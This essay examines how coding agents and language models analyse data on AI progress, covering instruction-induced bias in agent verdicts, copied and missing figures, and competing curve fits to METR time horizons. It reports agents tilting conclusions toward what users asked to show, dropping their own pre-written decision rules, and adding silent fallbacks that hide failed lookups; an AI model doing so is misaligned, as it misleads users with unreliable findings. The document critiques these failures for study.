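The share of Claude Code's verdicts supporting the hypothesis rose from 10% to 90%, but the estimates changed far too little to justify this. Even under the neutral request, a typical run contained about ten significant estimates in the hypothesised direction, so an agent could report only those without having to find new ones. Because the instruction asked for selection, the effect probably combines selective reporting with more generous verdicts. The instruction also goes further than most real requests, so the 90% figure is a poor guide to the effect of a mildly worded preference.

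The paper describes Claude Code's estimates as essentially unchanged, which is a little generous. The share of supporting estimates rose by about two fifths, and with 20 runs per condition, overlapping confidence intervals can't rule out a real increase. The methods also changed a great deal. For example, ordinary linear regression fell from 60% of Claude Code's models to 22%.

It is also unclear whether the instruction left Codex's estimates unaffected. The share of its estimates that significantly contradicted the hypothesis fell from 15.8% to 5.0%. Alizadeh and colleagues read this as a sign that the instruction wasn't steering Codex's choices, but steering would produce fewer contrary results. The confidence intervals overlap here as well, so the drop may be noise.

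The researchers attribute Claude Code's verdicts to its writing decision rules less often. A decision rule states in advance what would count as support, such as negative and significant effects on at least four of six survey questions. Under the neutral request, 11 of the 20 plans contained one, and under the confirmatory request, 8 did. Only three runs loosened a rule, one of them by raising its threshold to p = 0.10.

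Missing rules can't be the main explanation, though, because plans without a rule rose only from 9 to 12, while supportive verdicts rose by 16. By the paper's count, 10 of the 12 runs without a rule concluded in favour of the hypothesis, so the other 8 supportive verdicts came from the 8 runs that had one. Under the neutral request, none of the 11 runs with a rule did so. It is more telling that only 2 conclusions quoted a rule written beforehand, down from 10. Claude Code often still wrote a rule but then left it out of the conclusion.

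Technical skill doesn't prevent instructions from tilting the result. Claude Code, running the slightly older Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of tasks right in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), a test of recomputing published results.

### Pressure to find fault

A request can also push a model towards doubt. Balani and Panda gave a model fixed summaries of results, with no data to reanalyse, so that only the interpretation could change. They collected 30 responses for each combination of four kinds of result and four instructions, 480 in all. An AI judge compared each response with the correct interpretation.

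When the summary described a real and consistent effect, a neutral instruction produced no wrong conclusions. An instruction to be as critical as possible and look only for weaknesses produced 29 wrong conclusions out of 30. The model cited things like the sample size and the suspicious uniformity of the effects as reasons to distrust the result, but it didn't invent numbers.

Given the opposite instruction, to search hard for signs of significance, all 30 responses about a study too small to settle the question were wrong, mostly because they said too confidently that there was no effect. The user was hoping for an effect, so a change in the answer under pressure isn't always sycophancy. When the summary showed that response length explained an apparent effect, none of the 120 responses across all the instructions got the substance wrong. A visible, specific flaw seems to leave less room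 for interpretation than general uncertainty does.

The exact percentages need some caution. The paper says that two combinations account for nearly all the errors, but in its table they account for only about two thirds, and the small study under the critical instruction also has a 70% error rate. The judge also labeled many responses as both wrong in substance and shifted only in tone, although its instructions reserved the second label for responses that were right in substance.

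### Whether better models are easier to sway

Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, report that more capable models are easier to sway with instructions. They simulated hospital prices before and after a merger, so they knew the right answer. By the end of the period, the merger had raised prices by 8% in cardiology, 10% in maternity and 7% in emergency care, and had no effect in three other departments. The average effect across all six was 4.17%. Fourteen models analysed the data, each time after one of three requests: to determine whether mergers raise prices, to show that they do, or to show that they don't. Most models ran the analysis 30 times per request.

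The more accurate models tended to be less stable. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all gave much smaller estimates when asked to show that prices had not risen. Allen and Peterson suggest that a model that can analyse data in more ways has more ways to reach a desired answer, and that a model better at interpreting context may also be better at inferring what the user wants.

How much of this trade-off is real depends on how they measured stability. For each department they calculated

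$$\text{compliance} = \frac{\text{neutral estimate} - \text{estimate under negative pressure}}{\text{neutral estimate}},$$

and then averaged over the departments, with lower compliance counting as higher integrity. Suppose an accurate model says 4% when asked neutrally and 1% under pressure. Its compliance is 0.75. A poor model that says 20% and then 17% has moved by the same three points, but its compliance is only 0.15. A model that never finds any effect scores perfectly, because it has nothing to give up.

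The problem is worse in the three departments with no true effect, where an accurate model's neutral estimate is close to zero. A trivial change from 0.2% to 0.1% then counts as 50% compliance. A model that wrongly reports 4% everywhere avoids this, so the formula tends to penalise accurate models even if all models are equally easy to sway.

The measure also leaves out positive pressure, which tended to inflate the better models' estimates. A second scoring system, which awards up to nine points for good methods and correct answers, produces similar results, but the best models' scores have more room to drop on it. The pattern also held in a retail version of the data, but that version was the same simulation with new labels, so it adds little evidence.

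The best models of early 2026 were easy to sway on this task, and the drop in their raw estimates is enough to show this. It doesn't follow that capability itself makes models easier to sway, because the models come from four companies and differ in training as well as in skill. A fair test would compare changes in percentage points, in both directions, among models with similar neutral estimates.

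The fourteen models are also several generations old. Later experiments used newer models but did not measure accuracy and stability together, and their results don't support a simple ranking. Claude Code was far easier to steer than Codex in the immigration experiment, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported fewer false findings than GPT-6.1-Sol on the simulated data with no effects.

### "Show that" and "test whether"

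These experiments come mostly from social science and none used data on AI progress, so applying their findings to it is an inference. Two people might give the same coding agent METR's published figures, with one asking it to show that progress is accelerating and the other asking it to test whether progress is accelerating.

An agent asked to show acceleration could compare METR's doubling time for models since 2024 with the long-run figure and report that the pace has more than doubled. An agent asked to test for acceleration would have more reason to also fit a single straight trend and check whether it describes the data as well as a trend that steepens in 2024. The agent looking for acceleration could also report only the upper half of METR's range of estimates for Anthropic.

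Going by the immigration experiment, though, the agents might differ most in their conclusions. Both might find that progress sped up by 1.4x when the data include every developer, but one would write that AI progress is accelerating, and the other that there are signs of a modest speed-up that depends heavily on one company. A reader who compared only their graphs would not notice the disagreement.

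Data on AI progress probably leave more room for instructions to tilt the result than the data in most of the published studies did. There are only a few dozen models, nobody assigned them at random, and the analyst can choose the starting date, the measure and which companies to include. Asher's results suggest that searching for favourable specifications inflates estimates most in data like these. Some acceleration is probably real, though, so the more likely error is exaggerating its size. The merger data showed this pattern: the effect was real, and pressure for a positive result still tended to inflate it.

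Sceptics face the same problem when they ask an agent to show that the acceleration is an artefact. An agent told to find weaknesses will list them even for a sound result, and a long list can make a critical reanalysis look more rigorous than the original.

Neutral wording helps less if the person revises the request after seeing results. All these experiments fixed their requests in advance, and Gunsilius and colleagues explicitly exclude such revisions, which are normal in a quick analysis. For example, someone might ask whether progress is accelerating, get a nearly straight line, and then ask the agent to try data starting in 2024. Even if each request is reasonable, the person can still stop at the first graph they like.

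A more specific request would name the comparison, the starting date and the result that would count against acceleration. The user would still have to check the conclusion against those criteria, because Claude Code often ignored such rules after writing them.

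## Where the numbers come from

A carefully worded request doesn't help if the agent analyses the wrong numbers. Checking which numbers it used requires a dated record of where each one came from.

Suppose a spreadsheet lists a time horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR measured that value by running the model on its tasks. An agent can copy it from METR's table, and the copy is as good as the original if the agent copied it correctly and METR hasn't revised it since. An agent working from a screenshot of a chart has to estimate the height of a dot, and might write 300 or 350. If METR had never tested the model, the agent could convert a score on another index into minutes, as Naam did with ECI, but the result would also depend on the conversion formula. The agent can also supply a number itself, by recalling it from training data or making up a plausible one. Recall works worst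 for the newest models, which came out after the agent's training data ended. Those models are at the end of the trend line, where a wrong value changes the slope a lot.

### Copied values

Published figures change. In March 2026, METR fixed a mistake in its fitting procedure, a penalty that made every model's curve too shallow. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones (METR, 2026). Growth estimates based on February's figures are therefore somewhat too high.

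A March 2026 version of Wikipedia's *METR* article gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes in the text and 11 hours 59 minutes in the table, apparently because editors updated only one of them. The table also lists 5 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 3 hours 34 minutes for GPT-5, exactly METR's January values, so it probably combines one corrected figure with several uncorrected ones. The horizon rises 2.2-fold from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 in the table, but 2.7-fold if both figures are uncorrected. All of these figures belong to the same version of the benchmark, so an agent that checked only the benchmark version would miss the difference.

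Model names cause similar trouble. Anthropic released two different models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June and October 2024, and the same table gives 11 minutes for the first and 20 for the second. METR also tested two versions of GPT-4, from March and November 2023. On the old tasks, GPT-5 had 16 times the horizon of the November version, released 21 months earlier. That is about four doublings, or one every 5.2 months. If an agent pairs the November version's score with the March version's release date, the same four doublings take 29 months and the doubling time becomes 7.2 months. That is close to METR's well-known long-run figure, so a reader could easily mistake the error for confirmation of that figure.

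Unit errors are usually easier to spot. METR's January table gives horizons in minutes, while Wikipedia's gives them in hours, minutes and seconds. Code that keeps only the first number in each Wikipedia cell would turn 1 hour 10 minutes into 1 and leave 47 minutes as 47, which would probably stand out on a graph.

Copying a figure into a table can also remove its caveats. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. A column of numbers has no place for "at least", so 16 may well appear as an ordinary measurement. METR also said it could not produce a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, but some public tables list 11 hours 18 minutes instead of leaving the cell blank or adding a note.

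Even a source that credits the original can describe a number wrongly. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* page takes its values directly from METR, but describes a model's horizon as the longest task it can complete. METR defines the horizon as the task length at which a fitted curve puts the model's success rate at 50%, and success on tasks near that length is very uneven. When GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, METR found that it always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed at another third.

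Copies also make one measurement look like several. An agent that finds the same time horizon for a model on METR's site, Epoch AI's and Wikipedia may report that three sources agree, even though all three figures come from one METR measurement. If it merges the three lists without removing duplicates, the model counts three times in the fit.

### Missing rows and silent fallbacks

When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, none from before 2023. In a table of the new estimates, the other models have empty cells. A fitting routine can't use these, and a common one-line fix is to drop every row that contains one. This removes GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the trend starts in 2023. In METR's figures, starting in 2023 shortens the doubling time from 196 days to 131. An analyst could therefore report a much faster trend without deciding to shorten the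 period.

The opposite error is to fill the gap with something. A fallback is a value that code uses when it can't get the real one. Coding agents sometimes add fallbacks so that a program finishes instead of stopping with an error. A simple one looks like this:

```
try:
    horizon = get_horizon(model)
except Exception:
    horizon = previous_horizon
```

If the lookup fails for any reason, this code reuses the previous model's value. In mid-2026, METR's page listed three recent models as unmeasured. The code would give them the horizon of whichever model came before them, and the graph would show progress stopping. Someone could post it as evidence of a plateau. Running the code again would produce the same graph and no error message.

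A rounded zero can have a similar effect. Wikipedia's table gives GPT-2's 80% horizon as 0 seconds. Exponential trends are usually fitted to the logarithms of the horizons, and zero has no logarithm, so the agent must either drop GPT-2 or replace the zero with a small number. Choosing one second instead of a hundredth of a second raises the first data point in the trend by 6.6 doublings, even though both values look harmless.

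A safer program stops when a lookup fails, or marks each filled cell and counts them at the end. Checking the output for something known to belong there also helps. If an agent searches for models with published horizons and returns an empty file, the search is broken, because METR has published dozens. Without a known example, an empty file could also mean there was nothing to find.

### Claude Code and voting by mail

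Few people check a quick analysis number by number, but the political scientist Andrew Hall had one of his checked. On 3 January 2026, he released a paper that Claude Code had produced in under an hour, and he fully disclosed the use of AI. The paper repeated and extended a 2020 study that Hall co-wrote on whether mailing a ballot to every voter raises turnout or helps Democrats. The original study compared counties in California, Utah and Washington up to 2018, and Claude had to add the 2020, 2022 and 2024 elections. Graham Straus, a doctoral student, then collected the new data independently and without AI. *How Accurately Did Claude Code Replicate and Extend A Published Political Science Paper?* (Straus and Hall, 2026) compares his work with Claude's.

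Claude reproduced the original estimates exactly. The new data it collected were also very accurate. Thirty California counties had adopted the Voter's Choice Act, the state law the original study used to date the change, and Claude gave the right first election for 29 of them. It was wrong about Imperial County, where Straus had at first made the same mistake because the official website was confusing. For elections on which both collected data, Claude's vote shares and turnout figures correlated with Straus's at above 0.999.

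Claude's data were much less complete. Claude left out six races for governor and senator in Utah and Washington, although its instructions covered them. With one row per county and race, it missed 204 of the 582 rows it should have collected, or 35%. (These counts exclude California's 2021 recall election, which Straus chose to add.) The gap happened to have little effect on the estimates, because every county in those two states was already mailing ballots to all voters and none changed its policy in these years. In a list of AI models, losing a third of the rows could easily remove the models that determine the slope.

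Claude also made questionable choices when turning the data into variables. It defined turnout by votes cast for president, unlike the original study, and never calculated turnout for 2022. Even so, its estimates came out close to those from Straus's data:

| Effect, in percentage points | Original, to 2018 | Claude, to 2024 | Straus, same definition of the policy | Straus, all of California counted from 2020 |
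|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic vote share, allowing each county a curved trend | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Turnout, with no county trends | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Turnout, allowing each county a straight trend | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.2 |

The last column matters most. From 2020, California mailed ballots to all voters, whether or not their county had adopted the Voter's Choice Act. Claude followed Hall's instructions and kept dating the policy by each county's adoption of that law. When Straus counted every California county as having the policy from 2020, the estimated effect on Democratic vote share rose from 0.4 to 0.9 points, a larger change than all of Claude's missing and miscoded data had caused. Interviewed in Grossmann (2026), *Can AI 'vibe research' replace social science?*, Hall said that most research assistants would have done the same as Claude, but an exceptional one would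 have pointed out the problem. The list of adopters was accurate, so checking each county against it would not have revealed the problem.

The worst errors came when Claude went beyond the original design. It skipped Hall's requested comparison of the periods before and after 2018, and tested the effect of leaving out 2024 when the instructions said 2020. The paper described one analysis as covering only counties that eventually adopted the law, but the code explicitly included counties that never did. Claude also kept too few records of how it had collected the data, which makes its choices hard to trace. Straus and Hall suggest that the prompt may not have been specific enough about keeping records.

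This was a fairly easy test. Hall described it as close to a best case, with an existing method to follow and well-organised government data, and the instructions included specific web addresses. It was a single project, so 29 out of 30 is not a general accuracy rate for coding agents. Stronger agents have come out since and may well leave out fewer races, but someone collecting data on AI progress often has to work from company announcements and web pages that change without notice.

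### Checking "10x a year"

A forum post from early 2026, also called *METR Time Horizons* but with the subtitle "Now 10x/Year", can be checked against METR's published values. The post itself does not mention AI use. It reports two trends from METR's January update and takes 3.5 months as a typical doubling time for recent models, which gives the 10x. METR published both trends, but with different starting dates:

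| Models, according to the post | Doubling time in the post | Closest figure from METR | Models METR included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 and 2025 | 4 months | 131 days (4.3 months) | From 2023 |
| 2025 only | 3 months | 89 days (2.9 months) | From 2024 |

The post's labels seem to be a year late, probably because METR calls the 131 days the "post-2023 doubling-time". That sounds as if the period starts in 2024, but the data include GPT-4 from March 2023.

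METR's update gives no trend for 2025 alone, but its table contains enough data for a rough one. Claude Sonnet 3.7, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each set a new record that year, and a straight line fitted to the logarithms of their horizons gives a doubling time of about 120 days, or four months. The post's figures make it look as if growth was still speeding up in 2025, but METR's values suggest that growth was slower that year than over 2024 and 2025 together. Four models are too few to be confident of that, but they don't support the three-month figure.

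The post's broader point still holds, since METR's trend from 2024 implies growth of 17x a year, even faster than 10x. Its forecast is more sensitive to the choice of trend. A footnote projects horizons of about six months by early 2028 if the pace continues. With Opus 4.5 as the starting point and 167 working hours to a month, METR's 131-day doubling time would give about two months by then, and its 89-day doubling time about sixteen months.

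A commenter posted a data table labeled "generated by Claude from METR data". Disclosing the AI use and naming the source is good practice, but the label omits the date and the version of the tasks. Other commenters were reacting to the newly published horizon for Opus 4.6, which METR lowered within two weeks. Differences between the table and METR's current page may therefore come from METR's changes rather than Claude's mistakes. A fair check would use METR's data as it was when Claude made the table.

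### Recovering data from a figure

Sometimes the only public record of a number is a dot on a chart. Most charts of AI progress have a logarithmic axis, on which misplacing a dot by a given distance produces the same percentage error anywhere on the scale. Suppose an axis showing time horizons runs from one second to 40 hours over 500 pixels. It covers about 17 doublings, so placing a dot ten pixels too high adds about 27% to the horizon, whether the true value is a minute or a day.

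A chart saved as vector graphics, as in many scientific PDFs, is much better than a screenshot for recovering data, because the file stores the coordinates of every dot and line. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) describes a conventional program that reads these coordinates without human help. It typically recovers three to four significant figures, compared with perhaps two or three by hand. The axes limit its accuracy, because the program must work out the scale from tick marks and their printed labels. The program then redraws the chart from the recovered values and checks that the markers, lines and ticks match. This check does not cover text, so it would not by itself catch someone reading minutes as hours.

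Epoch AI researchers had already used a less automated version of this method to correct a famous result. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models to find out how to divide a fixed amount of computing power between a larger model and more training data. The result is known as the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model they built using it. One of their three methods fitted the formula

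$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $L$ is the model's prediction error, $N$ its number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it) and $D$ the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 245 of the data points from a published chart. Their account of the extraction does not mention AI use. Each dot's position gave a model's size and the computing power used to train it, and its colour gave the model's error. Some of the recovered values were imprecise. The axis for model size had no tick marks, so they lined the dots up with the middle of the text labels, and the colour scale had only 256 shades.

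The problems with the original fit were much larger than this imprecision. It implied training on about 70 tokens per parameter, but DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on about 20, in line with the other two methods. It also gave one quantity a confidence interval from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs. (Their working contains a slip. It multiplies 240 by 2,116, which is about 508,000, but the 600,000 comes from multiplying 240 by 2,500, a factor given just before.) Refitting the formula to the recovered data gave about 20 tokens per parameter.

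Hoffmann's team then confirmed that their code had averaged the errors across data points instead of adding them up, which made the fitting procedure stop too early. The recovered data could show that the fit was poor, but finding the cause required knowledge of the original code.

A second problem was that the paper rounded $\beta$ to 0.28, while a comment in its source file gave 0.2849. For a model trained on 100 billion tokens, this changes the last term of the formula by about 13%. Based on the likelihoods Besiroglu and colleagues report, rounding explains nearly 90% of the difference in fit between the published formula and their own. Someone who copied the formula correctly from the paper would therefore still have had a much worse one than DeepMind had.

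Later work supports the correction. Sun and Xiao decoded the same chart with their program and reached the same conclusion about the confidence interval. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested how well the original results held up under various changes and found the practical advice sound. Developers who had been increasing model size and training data in equal proportion had no reason to stop, but anyone who had used the published formula in a forecast needed to redo the forecast.

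## Choosing a curve and extrapolating it

Accurate data can still produce a bad forecast if the curve fitted to them is wrong. A fit is mis-specified when its formula, or its assumption about how errors behave, doesn't match the process that produced the data. More data and cleaner code don't fix this. No simple formula describes AI progress exactly, so analysts need to judge whether the mismatch matters for a particular use. For example, an exponential curve can forecast the next six months well but be badly wrong about 2030.

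### Three families of curves

Most arguments about the future of time horizons involve three families of curves. In the formulas below, $H$ is the horizon, $t$ is the date, and the analyst estimates the other quantities from the data.

| Curve | Formula | Speed of growth | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | $H = Ae^{kt}$ | $kH$ | The doubling time never changes |
| Hyperbola | $H = A/(t_s - t)^q$ | Proportional to $H^2$ if $q = 1$ | Doublings get shorter, and $H$ becomes infinite at $t_s$ |
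| Sigmoid | $H = L/(1 + e^{-k(t - t_m)})$ | $kH(1 - H/L)$ | Growth looks exponential at first, then levels off at $L$ |

On a hyperbola with $q = 1$, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many fit before the date $t_s$, which people call a singularity. With a larger $q$, the doubling times shrink more slowly, and for very large $q$ the curve is almost an exponential. A sigmoid adds the most per month at its inflection point, $t_m$, when it has reached half its ceiling.

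Nothing real becomes infinite, so a hyperbola has to fail before its singularity. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted one to world population and got a singularity on 13 November 2026. (The day was a joke, as it was von Foerster's birthday.) According to Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, population followed a hyperbola from about 1700 to 2000, but then fell behind it. For mid-2023, the 1960 formula gives more than 50 billion people, but the actual population was 8 billion. Yakovenko's replacement curve peaks in 2030 instead of going to infinity, which is more plausible, but its formula is built to peak in the same year as the refitted singularity, so the date of the peak is partly an assumption too.

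Curves that fit past data about equally well can give very different forecasts. Suppose the horizon now doubles about every four months. The table compares an exponential with a sigmoid that has reached 5% of its ceiling and a hyperbola on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

| Growth after | Sigmoid | Exponential | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.6x | 2.8x | 2.9x |
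| 2 years | 15x | 64x | about 415x |
| 3 years | 19x | 512x | almost 4 million x |

After six months the forecasts are within about 12% of each other. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 spans more than a factor of four, so six months of new measurements would hardly help in choosing between these curves.

A Bayesian reanalysis posted on LessWrong in February 2026 ran into this problem with METR's actual data. It modelled AI ability over time in four ways: as a straight line, as two different curves that bend upwards, and as a curve that levels off. All four predicted success on METR's tasks about equally well, each with an average squared error of 0.067. A METR researcher objected that the data going back to 2019 would rule some of them out, but when the author added the older models, the scores were still nearly equal. The forecasts differed much more. At 80% success, an even mix of the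 two upward-bending curves reached tasks that would take a human 125 years around April 2031, and the straight line reached them about 1.7 years later. The levelling curve almost never reached even one-month tasks.

The author discloses that Codex and Claude Code chose all the priors, which are the assumptions about plausible parameter values that a Bayesian analysis starts from. These priors seemed reasonable to the author. But priors have more influence on the forecast when the data don't determine the shape of the curve, so a person should check them.

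Long extrapolations from a single curve are common. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) fits an exponential to the 80% time horizons of ten models with "gpt" in their names, measured up to November 2025, and extends it to the end of 2030. Its description of the method doesn't mention AI use. Even if growth stays exponential, a seven-month doubling time would give an increase of about 440x over those five years, and a four-month one about 40,000x.

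### Raw values or logarithms

The usual way to fit a curve is least squares, which means choosing the parameters that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. An analyst can measure the errors on the raw values or on their logarithms:

$$\sum_i (H_i - \hat{H}_i)^2 \quad \text{or} \quad \sum_i (\log H_i - \log \hat{H}_i)^2,$$

where $H_i$ is a measured horizon and $\hat{H}_i$ is the curve's value on the same date.

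Suppose a curve gives 80 minutes for a model that METR measured at 100, and 2 minutes for a model measured at 1. The squared errors are 400 and 1 in raw minutes, so the second barely affects the fit. They are about 0.1 and 1 in base-2 logarithms, so the second matters more. A fit to raw values therefore depends mostly on the latest models, while a fit to logarithms gives the same percentage error the same weight anywhere on the curve. Logarithms are usually the better choice for time horizons, because the uncertainty is roughly proportional to the horizon.

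Either measure can be reasonable, but an analyst comparing two curves has to fit both in the same way. A curve fitted to logarithms is the best in its family on logarithms, but usually not on raw values. Scoring it on raw values against a curve that was fitted to them therefore puts it at a disadvantage unrelated to its shape.

### The hyperbola that seemed to win

This went wrong in *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates*, a 2025 LessWrong post that doesn't mention AI use. The author fitted hyperbolas to METR's time horizons up to GPT-5, using an idea from physics, where some quantities grow towards infinity as a material approaches a critical point. With $q = 2$, the total squared error was 0.21, against 1.29 for an exponential, and the curve reached its singularity in May 2026. The author noted that this would only mean AI could do software tasks of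 any length, but still moved towards shorter timelines.

Another user, gjm, read the code linked in the post and saw that it fitted the hyperbola to raw values and the exponential to logarithms. When gjm fitted the same exponential formula to raw values, its error fell twelvefold to 0.107, about half the hyperbola's. An earlier comment by gjm gives the hyperbola's error as 0.141, which is still higher than the exponential's. The exponential also did better when gjm fitted both curves to logarithms. These results removed the evidence for a singularity.

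The post also reported that the fit kept improving as $q$ increased, and that the singularity moved from November 2025 at $q = 1$ to December 2027 at $q = 5$, by between 181 and 196 days at each step. A hyperbola with a large $q$ approximates an exponential with growth rate $k$ if its singularity moves later by $1/k$ for each unit increase in $q$. The exponential that gjm fitted has $k = 1.84$ a year, so $1/k$ is 198 days. The hyperbolas were fitting better because they were approaching that exponential. The author stopped at $q = 3$, partly because such exponents are usually close to 1 in physics.

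That exponential doubles about every 4.5 months, while METR's long-run trend, fitted to logarithms, doubles about every seven. Most of the difference probably arises because fitting to raw values gives more weight to recent models. An analyst can therefore report much faster growth from the same data and type of curve by changing only the error measure.

The post's author checked the code, agreed with gjm, and put a notice at the top saying that the idea had no experimental confirmation so far. gjm, who had downvoted the post to stop it misleading people, then withdrew the vote. Without the shared code, readers would have seen only a graph on which the exponential curve missed the latest models, and they might reasonably have trusted the graph.

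The singularity dates for $q$ up to 3 have all passed, so those hyperbolas had already gone to infinity by 20 November 2026. Extended to that date, gjm's exponential gives a horizon of about 24 hours. News reports of METR's update put the horizon at about a working week, so the exponential was too low by less than a factor of two. This comparison is rough because METR has since changed its tasks.

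### The sigmoid dispute

The opposite claim is that growth is about to level off. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) fitted a sigmoid to METR's horizons for 15 record-setting models. METR had argued that the inflection point of any such curve lay far in the future, but the paper put it at 6 June 2025, eight months before publication. The paper doesn't mention AI use. It presents both a plateau and continued exponential growth as plausible, and argues that forecasters had dismissed a plateau too quickly.

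The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. As in the LessWrong post, the sigmoid was fitted to raw values and the exponential to logarithms, though here Ge and colleagues say that the comparison isn't fair. Refitting the exponential to raw values could only lower its error, but the paper doesn't report what the error would be.

They would have learned little even from a fair comparison on the same data, because the sigmoid was bound to fit at least as well as the exponential. A sigmoid with a very high ceiling and a distant inflection point is practically an exponential, so the exponential is a special case of the sigmoid and can't fit better than the full family. The date of the inflection point is more informative, but fragile. METR warns that when the data cover only the early part of a sigmoid, small differences in the data can lead to very different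 estimates of the ceiling. A sigmoid that has reached a third of its ceiling is only a third below the exponential it started on, and that gap is within METR's interval for a single model.

A new model soon exceeded the ceiling of the curve that Ge and colleagues fitted. A sigmoid's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after their curve's inflection point and had a horizon of 138 minutes on the tasks they used, so their ceiling can't be much above 4.6 hours. On METR's newer tasks, GPT-5's horizon was 214 minutes, and raising the ceiling in proportion would put it at about seven hours. Eleven days after the preprint's date, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours even after the correction in March.

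The paper's second model has a stronger argument behind it. It treats AI capability as the product of two technologies, the base model and reasoning, each with its own sigmoid. When one levels off, the other can keep capability growing. The fitted inflection points are November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stays close to METR's trend until July 2026 and then flattens, unless a new breakthrough of similar size occurs.

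Ge and colleagues also prove that a product of sigmoids grows exponentially at first and eventually levels off. But the proof uses a simplified version of their model in which percentage growth can only slow down, because the product's growth rate is the sum of the sigmoids' growth rates, and each of those falls over time. This doesn't match METR's data, in which doubling times have become shorter. The version Ge and colleagues fitted to the data is more credible because its growth can speed up when reasoning arrives, but the proof doesn't cover that version.

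The plateau hasn't appeared so far. Newsroom America reports that METR's November update still shows exponential growth on tasks that a program can check. But five months is a short test, and the exception for breakthroughs makes the model hard to refute. The stated goal of the version for ICML, a leading machine learning conference, is still to show how fragile exponential forecasts are. However, its title, "Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially", is a much stronger claim than the question in the preprint's title.

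Alexander (2026), in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, replied that every exponential eventually levels off, but rarely at the moment someone is analysing it. He cites repeated United Nations forecasts that falling birth rates would flatten out and repeated energy forecasts that solar installation would stop accelerating. In both cases the old trend mostly continued. He chose these examples because the forecasts failed, so they show that people can predict a plateau too early, but not how often they do.

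For someone who doesn't understand what drives a trend, Alexander recommends Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that a process will last about as long again as it already has. Under the simplest version, a trend that has lasted $T$ years ends within the next $s$ years with probability

$$\frac{s}{T + s}.$$

Counting from 2019, AI progress had lasted seven years, so Lindy's Law gives a 2/9, or 22%, chance that the trend ends within two years. The result depends heavily on the starting date. If the relevant process is training models to reason, which began publicly in September 2024, $T$ is only about 1.7 years and the chance rises to about 55%. Ge and Alexander disagree about whether reasoning is a new technology or one more step in a longer trend, and Lindy's Law can't settle that question.

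Alexander's other, more useful demand is that anyone who claims to understand the process should say how their model handles things like data centre growth and better algorithms. Ge and colleagues offer a mechanism, but they estimate it only from release dates and METR's task results, with no data on computing power or research. The same objection applies to most people who simply extend the exponential. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, METR doesn't use release dates to estimate horizons, so the exponential is a pattern found in the data rather than an assumption of the method. That makes it more believable as a description of the past, but it doesn't explain why the pattern should continue.

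### Testing curves on held-out data

A better way to compare curves is to fit them to data from earlier models and score their predictions on data from later models (the held-out data). A curve with many parameters then can't score well just by matching the points it was fitted to.

In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI did this with eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and predicted the scores of later models. It then added one more model, refitted the curves, and repeated the process until it had used all the data. It judged the curves mainly by their typical error over the next six months, a period it chose in advance. For METR's time horizons, it used logarithms, so a straight line in the study means exponential growth in the horizon.

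Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress on three of the four measures (ECI, METR's horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks) had sped up rather than followed a single straight line since 2023. The best predictor was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several upward-bending curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI says it can't determine a precise growth rate.

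A single straight line predicted best on the fourth measure, which came from WeirdML, a benchmark that gives models five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools. Recent training hasn't focused on that kind of task, which might explain why the result differed from the other three measures. But WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a speed-up would have been hard to detect. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers, and progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

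The shape of a curve also depends on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 started near the bottom of that range, and models were still crossing it in 2024. Some of the growth in horizons that year may therefore reflect the use of human time as the scale. This probably doesn't explain the whole acceleration, because Epoch AI also found an acceleration on the ECI, which doesn't use human time.

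Held-out testing is much fairer than the comparisons in the LessWrong post and the sigmoid paper, but Epoch AI still chose its candidates with hindsight. In June 2024 there were no public reasoning models, so nobody could have fitted a separate line to them. The study therefore supports the view that progress changed pace in late 2024 and then stayed at the new pace, but it doesn't show that this method would have predicted the change or will predict the next one.

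Later data fit the two lines. Using data into August 2026, Epoch AI reports that the best ECI score has risen in a straight line at 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for other models. That is 2.3 times as fast, within the range from April. The straight line is also some evidence against a nearby singularity, because a hyperbola with one would have bent upwards by now.

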